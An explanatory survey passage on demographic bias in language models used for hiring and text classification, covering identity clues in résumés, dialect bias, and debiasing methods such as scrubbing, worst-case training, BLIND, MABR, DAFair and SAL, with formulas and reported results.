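- **Languages.** The Singapore résumés listed different languages, which were enough to change the results in the follow-up test. The Sydney résumés removed this influence.
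- **Qualifications.** Tan and colleagues gave their applicants deliberate weaknesses, such as too little experience. The Sydney applicants met every mandatory requirement and most of the desirable ones. A small preference is more likely to change the decision about a borderline applicant, and no gap in shortlisting can appear if a model accepts everyone.
- **Models and sample size.** The Singapore study included large commercial models and used 100 original résumés. The Sydney study used nine smaller models and 20 original résumés, which makes small differences harder to detect.

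Languages are probably the most important of these, since they are the only one either study tested separately. If so, an employer could reduce the disparity by deleting one line, although it would lose useful information when a job requires a language.

Neither study shows that models disadvantaged people *because* they inferred those people's ethnicity. A model might reward Mandarin itself, much as the recruiters in the earlier example might have disliked the club itself. The effect on Malay and Indian applicants would be the same, but hiding their ethnicity more thoroughly would then help only to the extent that it also hid the language.

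### Clues that a model adds when it writes the résumé

Applicants increasingly use language models to write their résumés, and the model can add new clues to the applicant's gender or ethnicity. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company and paired each with 40 names, 20 German and 20 Turkish. They had several models write a résumé for every pair, then removed the names and converted gendered job titles to a common form. They then trained a simple program to guess the original name's gender or ethnicity from the remaining words.

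The program guessed gender correctly for 82.5% of the résumés written by GPT-4o mini, 87.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67% of those by a small Qwen model, where chance is 50%. The most revealing word was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which all three models used more in women's résumés. In men's résumés, GPT-4o mini more often used a version of *Fachmann*, a gendered word with the same meaning, and Gemini more often used *Profi*. A recruiter would be unlikely to see *Fachkraft* as a sign that the applicant was a woman, and a list of gendered words would probably omit it.

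The same program could hardly tell German from Turkish names, with an accuracy of 50% to 52% for those three models and at most 57% for a larger Qwen model. The profiles contained no ethnic clues to begin with, so this result is weak evidence about Turkish applicants' own résumés. It shows only that the models added few clues that a program counting single words could detect. A program that considered whole sentences might find more.

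Leininger and colleagues did not test any hiring decisions. They advise applicants to leave their names out when they ask a model to write a résumé. That would prevent this particular leak, whereas removing the name afterwards does not.

### Audits that leave the name in

Two of the largest recent hiring audits show the model a name, so they test whether identity affects decisions but provide less evidence about anonymised text. In the fourteen-model audit by Gao and colleagues, the two applicants in each pair differed only in name, so hiding it would eliminate any gap between them. The results therefore don't show how the same models would respond to an applicant's language or hobby.

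Keita and colleagues come closer in their audit of matched résumés, because they also varied affiliations, languages and descriptive words. Before looking at salaries, they checked whether four models could identify the applicants' race or ethnicity. The models recognised Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time. They recognised White versions only 8% of the time, and for most of the rest they answered that they could not tell.

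This near-perfect recognition did not consistently lead to different salary estimates. When the models acted as ordinary recruiters, GPT-3.5's estimates differed significantly between racial groups in 19 of 30 comparisons, while the Llama model's differed in none.

Keita and colleagues' results also suggest how large a difference might remain after anonymisation. With the name, title and pronouns held fixed, replacing the typically female descriptions with typically male ones raised the estimated salary by 1.0% to 2.9% in all eight combinations of four models and two recruiter roles. Deleting only the name line would not remove this difference. The difference may not be a response to gender, however, since "business leader" could reasonably imply a more senior candidate.

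Irrelevant changes can also alter a model's decision. In Gao and colleagues' audit, a small Llama model gave different answers for the two names in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs (about 15%). Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a net advantage of 3 percentage points for Black-sounding names.

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this instability in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*. They used embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement. Changing the race or sex suggested by a name pushed nearly 46% of the top five résumés out of that group. Substituting another name of the same race and sex had a similar effect. In one model, replacing line breaks with spaces displaced 73% of the top five.

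A changed ranking is therefore weak evidence of bias unless the researcher also tests changes that have nothing to do with identity. Rankings that consistently shift in one direction are better evidence. In the Mistral model that Seshadri and colleagues tested, replacing men's names with women's removed 63% of the top five résumés, but the reverse change removed only 28%. General instability in the rankings would not easily explain that difference.

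### Dialect

A person's writing style can reveal identity even if the text contains no personal details. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested this with a method from sociolinguistics in which people judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They showed language models tweets in African American Language and in standard American English and asked what the writers were like. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models more often associated the African American Language versions with traits such as "lazy" and "dirty". Neither larger models nor training on human feedback solved the problem.

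According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Hofmann and colleagues found that newer models at the time, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, described African Americans positively when race was mentioned openly but still responded negatively to the dialect. A test that only named the group would have missed this bias.

Later models also judge writers differently depending on their dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He asked yes-or-no questions about short texts that had the same content in each dialect. When the text was in African American Language, the models were on average 30.5 percentage points less likely to call the writer hireable and 77 points less likely to call the tone professional. All 19 models showed both gaps. But in a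 separate experiment with names, all 19 were more likely to call a person with a Black-sounding name hireable, by 3.1 points on average.

For these models, hiding names could leave a Black applicant who writes in the dialect worse off, because it would remove a small advantage and keep a much larger penalty. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest for auditors to see. The size of the penalty for real job applicants is uncertain, since the hireability result rests on 15 invented introductions packed with dialect features. Few people write a résumé that way, although more might do so in a chat with a recruiting program.

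Comparing candidates directly may increase the bias. Kondapally and colleagues asked three models to rate the writing in 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models treated the African American English versions more harshly when they saw the tweets side by side than when they rated each one separately. Forced choice does not explain this result, because the models rated on a scale from 1 to 5 and could give both tweets the same score.

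Kondapally and colleagues also found that telling the models which dialect each tweet used made the bias worse. This seems to conflict with Hofmann and colleagues' finding about open mentions of race, but naming a dialect is different from naming a race. A model may have learned to speak well of Black people as a group without learning to treat the dialect with respect.

As with Mandarin in Singapore, these experiments do not establish that the models first inferred the writer's race. The models might be penalising what they treat as bad grammar. This affects the choice of remedy, because a model that penalises the dialect itself will continue to do so even if it cannot tell who speaks it.

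### Identity inferred during a conversation

Most of these audits ask a model what it has inferred, but the answer can be misleading. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) compared three small models' answers with the models' internal representations, the numbers a model computes. They built 14,000 conversations in which a user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or personality traits. In some, every topic fitted a stereotype of one group. They then used a probe, a simple program they had trained to read a user's stated identity from the model's representations.

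In Google's Gemma model, the probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time after conversations full of stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. In a Llama model, the rates were 24.6% and zero. But when users asked directly about their own race or another trait, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers.

An auditor who relied on those answers would wrongly conclude that the models had inferred nothing. Less direct requests sometimes revealed what the models had inferred. After one such conversation, the Llama model wrote a story about a festival from the user's culture and filled it with Korean street food and pop music.

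When users stated their gender and then discussed topics stereotypically associated with another gender, the probe predicted the wrong gender from the Llama model's representations up to 38.6% of the time. This suggests that giving a résumé scorer correct information about an applicant may not stop it from relying on stereotyped clues.

A probe may detect information that a model represents but doesn't use. Neplenbroek and colleagues also took their readings after inserting the start of a sentence about what the user's race or another trait is, which may have prompted the model to guess. The festival story is better evidence that the inference can affect what a model writes, but the user's culture was relevant to that request, so the story does not show that the model would score a job applicant differently.

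### From invented résumés to real applicants

Tan and colleagues deliberately drew their clues from common stereotypes, and used the recovery test partly to check that the clues worked. On the same test, 32 working professionals in Singapore achieved an F1 of 0.96 for gender and 1.00 for ethnicity. Many real applicants would be harder to identify. A Malay woman, for example, may list no hobbies, or may list chess and a robotics club. The reported scores therefore should not be used as estimates of real recoverability in the formula for how much of a biased gap remains after deletion.

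Real résumés could also reveal more than invented ones, because they contain clues that no researcher thought to insert. *Fachkraft* is one example, and employers, schools and college affiliations, which Karvonen and Marks tested in 2025, may provide others. Measuring how well these clues identify people would require a large set of real applications from people who had stated their race and sex. That set still would not show what caused any difference in outcomes, since real applicants differ in their qualifications. Invented résumés are better for that because the researcher can hold everything else constant.

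The most important limit for identity-blind training is that the hiring audits mostly tested general-purpose models that had never been trained on an employer's past decisions. If those decisions were biased, using identity would help a model predict them. A model that can recognise a Vietnamese applicant but scores them the same as an Anglo one may start scoring them differently after an employer fine-tunes it on biased records. Chen and Xiao's tiny score differences are little reassurance to a developer who plans to train a model on past decisions, and their recovery results show that the model would have plenty of clues to identity to learn from.

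## Training methods that use no information about groups

Several training methods change which words or examples a model learns from most, without using group labels. An employer that fine-tunes a model on old hiring records, for example, could use one of them instead of trying to remove every clue to applicants' identities, which is difficult. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on guessing occupations from biographies and classifying short online texts.

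### Deleting identity words

The simplest method, which researchers call scrubbing, is to delete identity words from the training text. It needs a list of such words but no group labels.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) scrubbed identity terms from comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to label comments as toxic or harmless. Such models often flag harmless comments that mention gay people, because "gay" appears in 0.5% of the training comments but in 3% of the toxic ones. Scrubbing clearly reduced bias only in a version of the model that had never been pretrained. In the pretrained version, the pattern of bias across identity terms hardly changed (the correlation between before and after was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match). Balancing the numbers of men's and women's biographies in each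 occupation also did little to reduce the pretrained model's bias.

Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, got a similar result with BERT, a slightly older model. Across 50 identity terms, BERT wrongly flagged an average of 7.3% of harmless test sentences as toxic without scrubbing and 7.7% with it. They attribute this to associated words standing in for the deleted ones. In pretraining, BERT learns to predict hidden words from the words around them, so it links "gay" with the insults that often appear near it online. If fine-tuning then teaches the model that those insults are toxic, it can treat "gay" as toxic too, even though the word never appears in the fine-tuning data.

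To test this, Panda and colleagues also hid the words most closely associated with each identity term. They found them with pointwise mutual information,

$$\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

which is high when two words occur together more often than they would by chance. The average false positive rate fell to 1.8%, and the rate for sentences containing "gay" fell from nearly 100% to below 40%. Hiding 30% of all words at random had no such effect, so the choice of words evidently mattered.

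Scrubbing worked better on biographies. It reduced BERT's typical gap in true positive rate between men and women from 14.5 percentage points to 10.3, with almost no loss of accuracy. Also hiding words associated with gender reduced the gap to 8.8 points but lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.4%. Some of those words were probably useful for the task. For example, "software" appears more often in men's biographies but also helps identify a person's job.

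Classifying the biographies is more like scoring résumés than classifying the Wikipedia comments is. An employer can delete pronouns from both old and new résumés, but a comment about gay people usually has to mention them. Even so, scrubbing the biographies left about 70% of the gap.

### Training for the worst-off examples

A developer can also change how much each example counts in training without changing the text. Ordinary training minimises the average loss across examples, where the loss on each example measures how badly the model predicts its label. A small group contributes little to this average, so a model can do badly on that group and still have a low average loss.

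Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proposed minimising the loss of the worst-off examples instead, whoever they belong to. The simplest version of this idea minimises

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)\big]\right\},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on an example and $\alpha$ is a fraction that the developer chooses. The best $\eta$ is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction, so the whole expression equals the average loss of the worst-off $\alpha$ of the examples. Hashimoto and colleagues' own version squares the excess over $\eta$, which gives the very worst examples even more influence.

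The method guarantees an upper limit on every group's average loss, provided each group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. For a training set of $N$ examples, *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) gives this limit as the average of the $N\alpha$ largest losses. The developer needs to know roughly how small the smallest group is, but not who belongs to it.

Suppose an employer has ten résumés, eight from a majority group and two from a minority, and sets $\alpha$ to 20%. Two models have these losses:

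| | Each majority résumé | Each minority résumé | Average of all ten | Average of the worst two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.9 |
| Model G | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

Ordinary training selects Model F, and worst-case training selects Model G. Suppose a clerk recorded the wrong outcome for two of the majority résumés, and Model F has a loss of 1.5 on each because it predicts the true outcome. Because those two are now its worst examples, worst-case training will push the model to fit the clerk's mistakes, and the minority's losses will no longer count toward the training objective.

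In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found this problem in real data. On the COMPAS reoffending records, worst-case training was less accurate than ordinary training, both overall and for the worst-off of four groups defined by race or sex. Its accuracy also jumped up and down during training. When they removed the 1,000 of the 5,049 records that an ordinary model fitted worst, worst-case training became stable and worked well. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, which affected ordinary training slightly and worst-case training badly.

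Their remedy is to discard a set fraction of the examples, those with the highest losses, and train on the highest-loss examples that remain. In the example above, this would remove the two mislabelled résumés, and training would again take the minority's losses into account. The remedy works only if the mislabelled examples have higher losses than the minority's examples, because otherwise it would discard the minority's examples instead.

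Hiring raises another difficulty, because nobody can predict perfectly who will get a job. With $\alpha$ at 20%, the method guards against every reweighting of the data that counts no example more than five times ($1/\alpha$). Suppose at least 10% of résumés of each kind led to a hire and at least 10% to a rejection. One of these reweightings then makes hires and rejections equally common for every kind of résumé, so no model can predict better than chance on the reweighted data. With the usual logarithmic loss and plenty of data, the model with the lowest worst-case loss therefore gives everyone a score of 50%.

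In the earlier example of biased recruiters and the club, this would remove the gap entirely. But the model would also give applicants the same score whether or not they had taken the programming course, which was a useful sign of who could do the job, so the employer could not use the scores to choose anyone.

Large models can memorise their training data, which brings every loss close to zero and leaves worst-case training with few high-loss examples to improve. *Contextures* (2025) notes that worst-case training may then produce nearly the same model as ordinary training, unless the developer stops training early, regularises the model strongly or changes the loss.

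The method suits tasks where the aim is simply to predict well for everyone. Hashimoto and colleagues tested it on autocomplete, using simple models trained on 366,361 tweets in African American and standard American English. They asked crowdworkers to retype tweets with these models' help, then used the answers to simulate how the user base would change. For people retyping African American English, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Results for the other users fell slightly. Hashimoto and colleagues call their approach unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the examples it treats as worst off may not belong to the groups that have faced discrimination.

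In 2021, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues proposed a simpler related method called Just Train Twice. The developer trains a model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with those examples weighted several times as heavily. Researchers often compare later methods with it.

### BLIND and the success detector

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, look for examples that are suspiciously easy. They reason that a model has an easier job when it can use a demographic shortcut, such as guessing "nurse" whenever a biography seems to be about a woman. Their method works as follows:

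1. The main model reads a text and predicts its label, such as an occupation.
2. A much smaller model, the success detector, receives the main model's representation of the text but not the correct label. It predicts whether the main model will be right.
3. If the detector confidently predicts what actually happens, the example counts for less in the main model's training.
4. Both models keep training together, so the weights change as the main model learns.

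The loss on each example is

$$-(1-p_s)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y.$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability that the main model gives to the correct label, $p_s$ is the probability that the detector gives to the main model's actual success or failure, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the down-weighting. If $\gamma$ is 2, an example with $p_s=0.5$ keeps a quarter of its weight and one with $p_s=0.9$ keeps a hundredth.

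Orgad and Belinkov also built a version that uses group labels. It replaces the success detector with one that predicts the person's race or gender, and gives less weight to examples where this prediction is easy. The two versions are otherwise almost identical, which makes the comparison unusually clean.

One task was to decide whether a tweet was happy or sad, with emojis supplying the correct answers and the writer's dialect standing in for race. The other was to guess occupations from biographies. These are the results for BERT, with the typical TPR-gap in percentage points:

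| Training method | Accuracy on tweets | Racial gap on tweets | Accuracy on biographies | Gender gap on biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.9% | 26.7 | 86.4% | 13.6 |
| Scrubbing | not tested | not tested | 86.3% | 12.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 76.7% | 19.4 | 84.6% | 13.6 |
| BLIND | 76.1% | 24.0 | 82.6% | 13.7 |
| Version with group labels | 76.2% | 12.4 | 83.4% | 12.2 |

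On tweets, BLIND reduced the gap by 2.7 points, while the version with group labels reduced it by 14.3. On biographies, BLIND did not reduce BERT's gap. The gap in DeBERTa, a newer model, fell from 13.4 to 12.3 points, but the drop was not statistically significant.

BLIND did better on sufficiency, which measures whether a given prediction means the same thing for men and women and is zero for an unbiased model. BLIND lowered BERT's score on biographies from 1.56 to 1.10. Scrubbing, which deletes names and pronouns, lowered it to 0.90 with less loss of accuracy, and also did better than BLIND on the TPR-gap.

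Even the small improvement on tweets may have little to do with shortcuts. As a control, Orgad and Belinkov trained the detector on random labels, so it could not learn to predict success. The racial gap with this control was 25.3 points for BERT and 24.3 for DeBERTa, compared with 24.0 and 24.3 with BLIND. BLIND modestly beat the control on a measure of how much predictions varied with race overall.

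A detector that always predicted success would have been almost as accurate as the one BLIND used. BLIND's detector was right 76% of the time on tweets and 85% on biographies, while BERT trained with BLIND was itself right about 76% and 83% of the time. In practice, the detector reduced the weight of about 95% of the examples that BERT got right, but only 22% to 33% of those BERT got wrong. BLIND is therefore similar to Just Train Twice, since both increase the relative weight of examples the model gets wrong.

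### MABR and detectors at every layer

A model such as BERT processes text in a series of layers, and different layers may pick up different kinds of bias. *MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) therefore attaches a success detector to every layer. After one ordinary pass through the training data, it flags the examples on which a detector confidently predicts that the main model will succeed. It also flags the examples that the main model gets wrong, in case the detectors find only the obvious biases.

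At each layer, another small model, called a discriminator, then tries to tell flagged examples from the rest. The main model learns to do its task while making the discriminators fail. If $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the main model's text encoder, each training step is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{main}}}{\partial\theta}-\sum_{l}\frac{\partial L^{\,l}_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\theta}\right),$$

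where $\eta$ is now the size of the step, $L_{\text{main}}$ is the loss on the task and $L^{\,l}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of the discriminator at layer $l$. The second minus sign makes the encoder change in the direction that increases the discriminators' losses. If this works, flagged and unflagged examples come to look alike inside the model.

Yin and colleagues used the same two tasks and report much larger improvements than Orgad and Belinkov did. In BERT, their method, MABR, reduced the racial gap on tweets from 24.3 points to 13.7 and the gender gap on biographies from 13.5 to 10.1. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points on tweets and 1.2 on biographies. BLIND's gaps in the same comparison were 20.2 and 13.6. MABR also matched or beat two methods that use group labels to remove information about race or gender from a model's representations. Multilayer detection mattered mainly for biographies,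 where the gap was 12.8 points without it.

There are three reasons to be cautious about these figures. Yin and colleagues report no control with randomly flagged examples, so some of the improvement could come from adversarial training in general. They also leave out the strongest rival method, the version of BLIND that uses group labels. Finally, it is unclear which second model they tested. They name DeBERTa when describing the experiments but RoBERTa when giving the results, and on biographies their sufficiency scores for ordinary fine-tuning and four rival methods are all within 0.003 of those Orgad and Belinkov had reported for DeBERTa.

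### When difficulty is a poor guide to bias

Worst-case training, Just Train Twice, BLIND and MABR all use the ease or difficulty of an example as a sign of bias. The tweet experiments suit this assumption well. Orgad and Belinkov arranged the training data so that 70% of happy tweets were in African American English and 70% of sad ones were in mainstream English. Dialect was therefore a shortcut that worked for 70% of the examples, and giving more weight to the other 30% teaches a model to rely on more than dialect. The test data were balanced, so a model that still used the shortcut did badly. The labels came from the emoji in each tweet, so they did not depend on anyone's opinion of Black people.

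Reweighting training examples can fail when hiring records are biased. Suppose past recruiters rejected every qualified woman, so no record shows a woman getting the job. The shortcut "reject women" would then match every woman's record. Whatever weights a developer gave the records, the model would have no examples from which to learn that women can be qualified.

If recruiters rejected only some qualified women, the records conflict, and a high loss does not identify the unfair decisions. Methods that concentrate on high losses favour whichever outcome the model gave a low probability, whether or not it was fair. Suppose a model has learned from men's records to give a particular résumé an 80% chance of being hired. If recruiters unfairly rejected a woman with that résumé, her record has a loss of $-\ln 0.2$, or about 1.6. If they hired her, the loss is only about 0.2. These methods will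 therefore push the model towards repeating the unfair rejection. If the model had given her a 20% chance instead, the fair decision would have had the higher loss, and the same methods would have helped her.

Examples can also be easy for good reasons. Orgad and Belinkov cite an argument that all simple correlations in complex language tasks are spurious. That is more plausible for reading comprehension tests than for résumés, where a nursing licence is a simple and excellent sign that someone can work as a nurse. BLIND lowered BERT's accuracy on the biographies by almost four points, which suggests that it discounted some useful evidence along with the shortcuts.

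### Group labels in the choice of settings

A method that trains without group labels can still need them when the developer chooses its settings. For example, Orgad and Belinkov tried 20 combinations of BLIND's two main settings. Some barely change the model, and others make it collapse.

| Method | Identity information needed for training | How the developer chooses settings |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing | A list of identity words | Hiding associated words too requires a threshold, which Panda and colleagues chose by accuracy |
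| Worst-case training | A minimum size for the smallest group | From that assumed size |
| Just Train Twice | None | By measuring results on examples with group labels |
| BLIND | None | The strongest settings that keep 95% of the best accuracy |
| MABR | None | The longest training that keeps 98% of the best accuracy |

A developer can apply BLIND's rule without group labels, but Orgad and Belinkov arrived at it by measuring bias across many settings on these same two tasks. An employer would have to trust that the rule also works for résumés. Both the BLIND and MABR papers mention a selection criterion called distance to optimum, which combines accuracy with measured bias. Neither paper makes entirely clear how this fits with its claim to choose settings without group labels. Orgad and Belinkov advise developers to collect a small set of examples with group labels to check whether the method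 has worked.

Just Train Twice uses no group labels in training, but it does use them to evaluate models and choose between them. In American law, an employer who chose a model this way would face Scalia's objection to making decisions because of their racial outcomes.

### Chat models and a method that uses group labels

These experiments used BERT, DeBERTa and RoBERTa, which are small by current standards, to sort short texts into fixed categories. The papers that introduced BLIND and MABR don't report tests on chat models. Both methods would need some adapting for chat, because a success detector needs a correct answer to check against and most chat requests don't have one. Preference training might offer a substitute, since a detector could predict when the reward model will agree with people about which of two responses is better.

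Developers could instead tell a trained chat model to avoid bias. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared several such instructions and found that none consistently kept a model's existing biases out of its answers. But prompting does not change the model's weights, so this result is weak evidence about what training could do.

A recent method for chat models does use group labels. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, call it FARO and apply it to the reward model. They train on PRISM, a dataset that records people's preferences between responses along with sociodemographic information. One version requires the reward model to give the preferred response about the same average probability in every group. Training solves

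$$\min_{\phi}\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;L(\phi)+\lambda^{\top}C(\phi),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's internal numbers, $L$ is its ordinary loss and $C$ measures how far the groups differ beyond a permitted amount. The penalties $\lambda$ rise for as long as the groups differ too much.

Choi and colleagues tested the result on BBQ, a question set in which some questions lack the context needed to answer them. On those questions, a model should say it doesn't know instead of relying on a stereotype. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the bias score on these questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy on them fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. The same version of FARO lowered the score from 11.9 to 9.2 in Phi-3-Mini and from 11.4 to 9.1 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B.

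These reductions are hard to attribute to the group labels alone, because Choi and colleagues compare FARO with the original chat models and give no BBQ results for an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences. They also describe a reward model that doesn't use demographic attributes, but report no results for it in their main experiments. The BBQ tests used the reward model to choose among fixed answers, so they don't show how a chat model trained on its scores would behave.

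Group labels do not correct biased training labels either. FARO requires the reward model to match people's preferences equally well across groups. If people in every group preferred the same stereotyped response, a reward model could meet this requirement by learning the stereotype.

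## Training methods that replace group labels with word lists, profiles or inferred groups

BLIND and similar methods try to reduce racial or gender bias without specifying race or gender during training. Other methods specify these attributes, or use text that reveals them, but don't need a record of anyone's group. Instead, the developer supplies a list of gendered words, a few sentences about each group, people's descriptions of themselves, or a guess at each person's group, depending on the method.

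### Swapping names and pronouns

In counterfactual augmentation, the developer copies each training text, changes the identity words in the copy and trains the model on both versions. An employer would copy each old résumé, replace a woman's name with a man's or the reverse, and keep the same recorded outcome.

Swapping names stops the name from predicting the outcome but does not change the proxies. Suppose that names had also revealed the applicants' group in the club example. After the swaps, résumés with either kind of name would have the same hiring rates, 24% for those that list the club and 36% for the rest. The name would not affect the predictions of a model trained on them, but the gap between groups would remain 7.2 points, the same as if the employer had deleted the names. Swapping could still work better than deletion on a pretrained model, because it provides evidence against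 an association learned in pretraining, whereas deletion provides none.

Swapping words correctly is difficult, especially for religion. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, tested word swaps on real-world text, using lists of 142 terms for each sex and similar lists for age and religion. A reviewer who checked samples of 100 sentences judged only 40% of the simple swaps correct for gender, 23% for age and 6% for religion. A more careful version, which used a language model to check grammar and context, made the right decision for 77%, 78% and 46% of sentences, respectively. It did so partly by leaving most sentences unchanged, and altered only 2% of those about age and 6% of those about religion. Religion is probably harder to swap because writers seldom mention it unless it matters to the sentence, whereas they often use "he" or "she"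 when the person's sex is irrelevant.

Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on text from which they had also removed strong stereotypes. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on unaltered text, a comparison that many earlier studies had left out. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the careful swaps:

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on unaltered text | Fine-tuned on swapped text |
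|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for stereotyped sentences (neutral is 50%) | 64.1% | 60.3% | 62.5% |
| Gender bias score on BBQ questions (neutral is 0) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.077 |
| Imbalance in completions about typically male jobs | 0.290, towards men | 0.304, towards men | 0.026, towards men |
| Imbalance in completions about typically female jobs | 0.211, towards women | 0.100, towards women | 0.245, towards women |

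Ordinary fine-tuning improved the first two measures more than swapping did, so the improvements between the first and last columns shouldn't be credited to swapping. Swapping had a clear effect only on how the model completed sentences such as "The nurse is a...". It nearly removed the tilt towards men in typically male jobs, but left a larger tilt towards women in typically female jobs than ordinary fine-tuning did. Görge and colleagues attribute this overcorrection to swapping only male terms for female ones, which they did because the text mentioned women less often.

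Swaps may have more effect earlier in a model's training. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took early snapshots of two OLMo 2 models and reran a short stretch of pretraining, after changing stereotypical pronouns to those of the other sex in documents that mentioned certain professions. They tested the models on sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", where the model must work out whom "she" refers to. A biased model answers more accurately when the pronoun fits the stereotype. The swaps reduced this gap in accuracy in both models, compared with retraining on the unaltered text, for both typically male and typically female professions. The researchers measured the effect immediately after the altered stretch, so it may not survive the rest of pretraining.

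### DAFair and typical sentences about each group

A developer can also describe the groups to the model and train it not to associate a text with either one. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2024) do this with DAFair, a method they present in *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information*. They had ChatGPT write ten pairs of sentences for each task, such as "This biography is about a man" and "This biography is about a woman". During fine-tuning, DAFair repeatedly picks four pairs at random and compares them with each training text.

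Let $x$ be the model's representation of a biography, and $a$ and $b$ its representations of the two sentences in a pair. DAFair turns the similarities into two shares that add up to 1:

$$d=\left(\frac{e^{x\cdot a}}{e^{x\cdot a}+e^{x\cdot b}},\;\frac{e^{x\cdot b}}{e^{x\cdot a}+e^{x\cdot b}}\right).$$

It then adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{j}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_j,u).$$

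Here $j$ runs over the pairs, $u$ is an even split, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the shares are from it. Its value is 0 for a 50–50 split, 0.02 for 60–40 and 0.37 for 90–10. The developer sets $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty, as high as possible while keeping 97% of the original accuracy. Choosing $\lambda$ this way requires no group labels.

When BERT was trained to guess occupations, DAFair reduced the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 14.7 to 12.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 83.4% to 82.3%. On tweets, the racial gap fell from 25.3 to 21.7 points and accuracy from 79.2% to 77.2%. BLIND left gaps of 13.8 points on occupations and 22.7 on tweets, but its tweet results varied so much between runs that it is uncertain whether DAFair does better there.

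DAFair therefore left about 85% of each gap. Iskander and colleagues did not compare it with scrubbing, which had left about 70% of a similar gap on biographies in Panda and colleagues' experiments. DAFair did better than methods that learn from group labels when those methods had up to 100 labelled tweets or 1,000 labelled biographies, but worse when they had about 1,000 tweets or 100,000 biographies. It is most useful to a developer who has almost no labels.

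### Erasure with group labels

DAFair's penalty is zero when $x\cdot a=x\cdot b$, meaning the text's representation has no component along the line between the two sentences' representations. Training only pushes the model towards this result, whereas erasure achieves it directly by removing chosen directions from representations the model has already computed.

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, describe a form of erasure called SAL, which uses group labels to choose the directions. For each of $n$ training examples, let $x_i$ be the representation and $z_i$ a list with a 1 for the person's group and a 0 for every other group. SAL computes the cross-covariance matrix

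$$\Omega=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i z_i^{\top}.$$

Each column of $\Omega$ is one group's average representation, multiplied by that group's share of the data. Singular value decomposition then finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how strongly the representations vary with the labels along each one. SAL removes the top few directions. It can find at most one per group, so at most two for men and women.

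Shao and colleagues tested SAL on 15,000 word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. Half of the words had masculine associations and half had feminine ones. A linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers, could tell the two halves apart perfectly, both before erasure and after SAL removed one direction. Removing two directions reduced its accuracy to 50.2%, about the same as guessing. SAL does not remove information that only a more complicated classifier can detect, so they also built a version that removes some of it.

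Removing all of a group label's directions gives every group the same average representation. Any score that is a weighted sum of the remaining numbers then has the same average in each group, whether or not the groups are equally qualified. In the club example, this would close the whole gap, because the club is the only thing that distinguishes the groups' résumés. But SAL does not distinguish useful proxies from useless ones, so in the programming course example it would also remove the course, and accuracy would fall from 70% to 52%.

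### How H-SAL uses people's descriptions of themselves

Several methods don't need a group label matched to each person. Shao, Ziser and Cohen's *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (2023) presents a method for developers who have the group labels but cannot match them to people. The method alternates between guessing which label belongs to which person and erasing the directions in the model's representations that correlate with the guessed labels. *What's in a Name?* trains a model to predict people's occupations, and penalises any correlation between the probability the model gives to a person's true occupation and the word embedding of that person's name.

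Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, use what people write about themselves. Their method, H-SAL, is SAL with the group label $z_i$ replaced by $h_i$, a model's representation of the person's self-description:

$$\Omega=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i h_i^{\top}.$$

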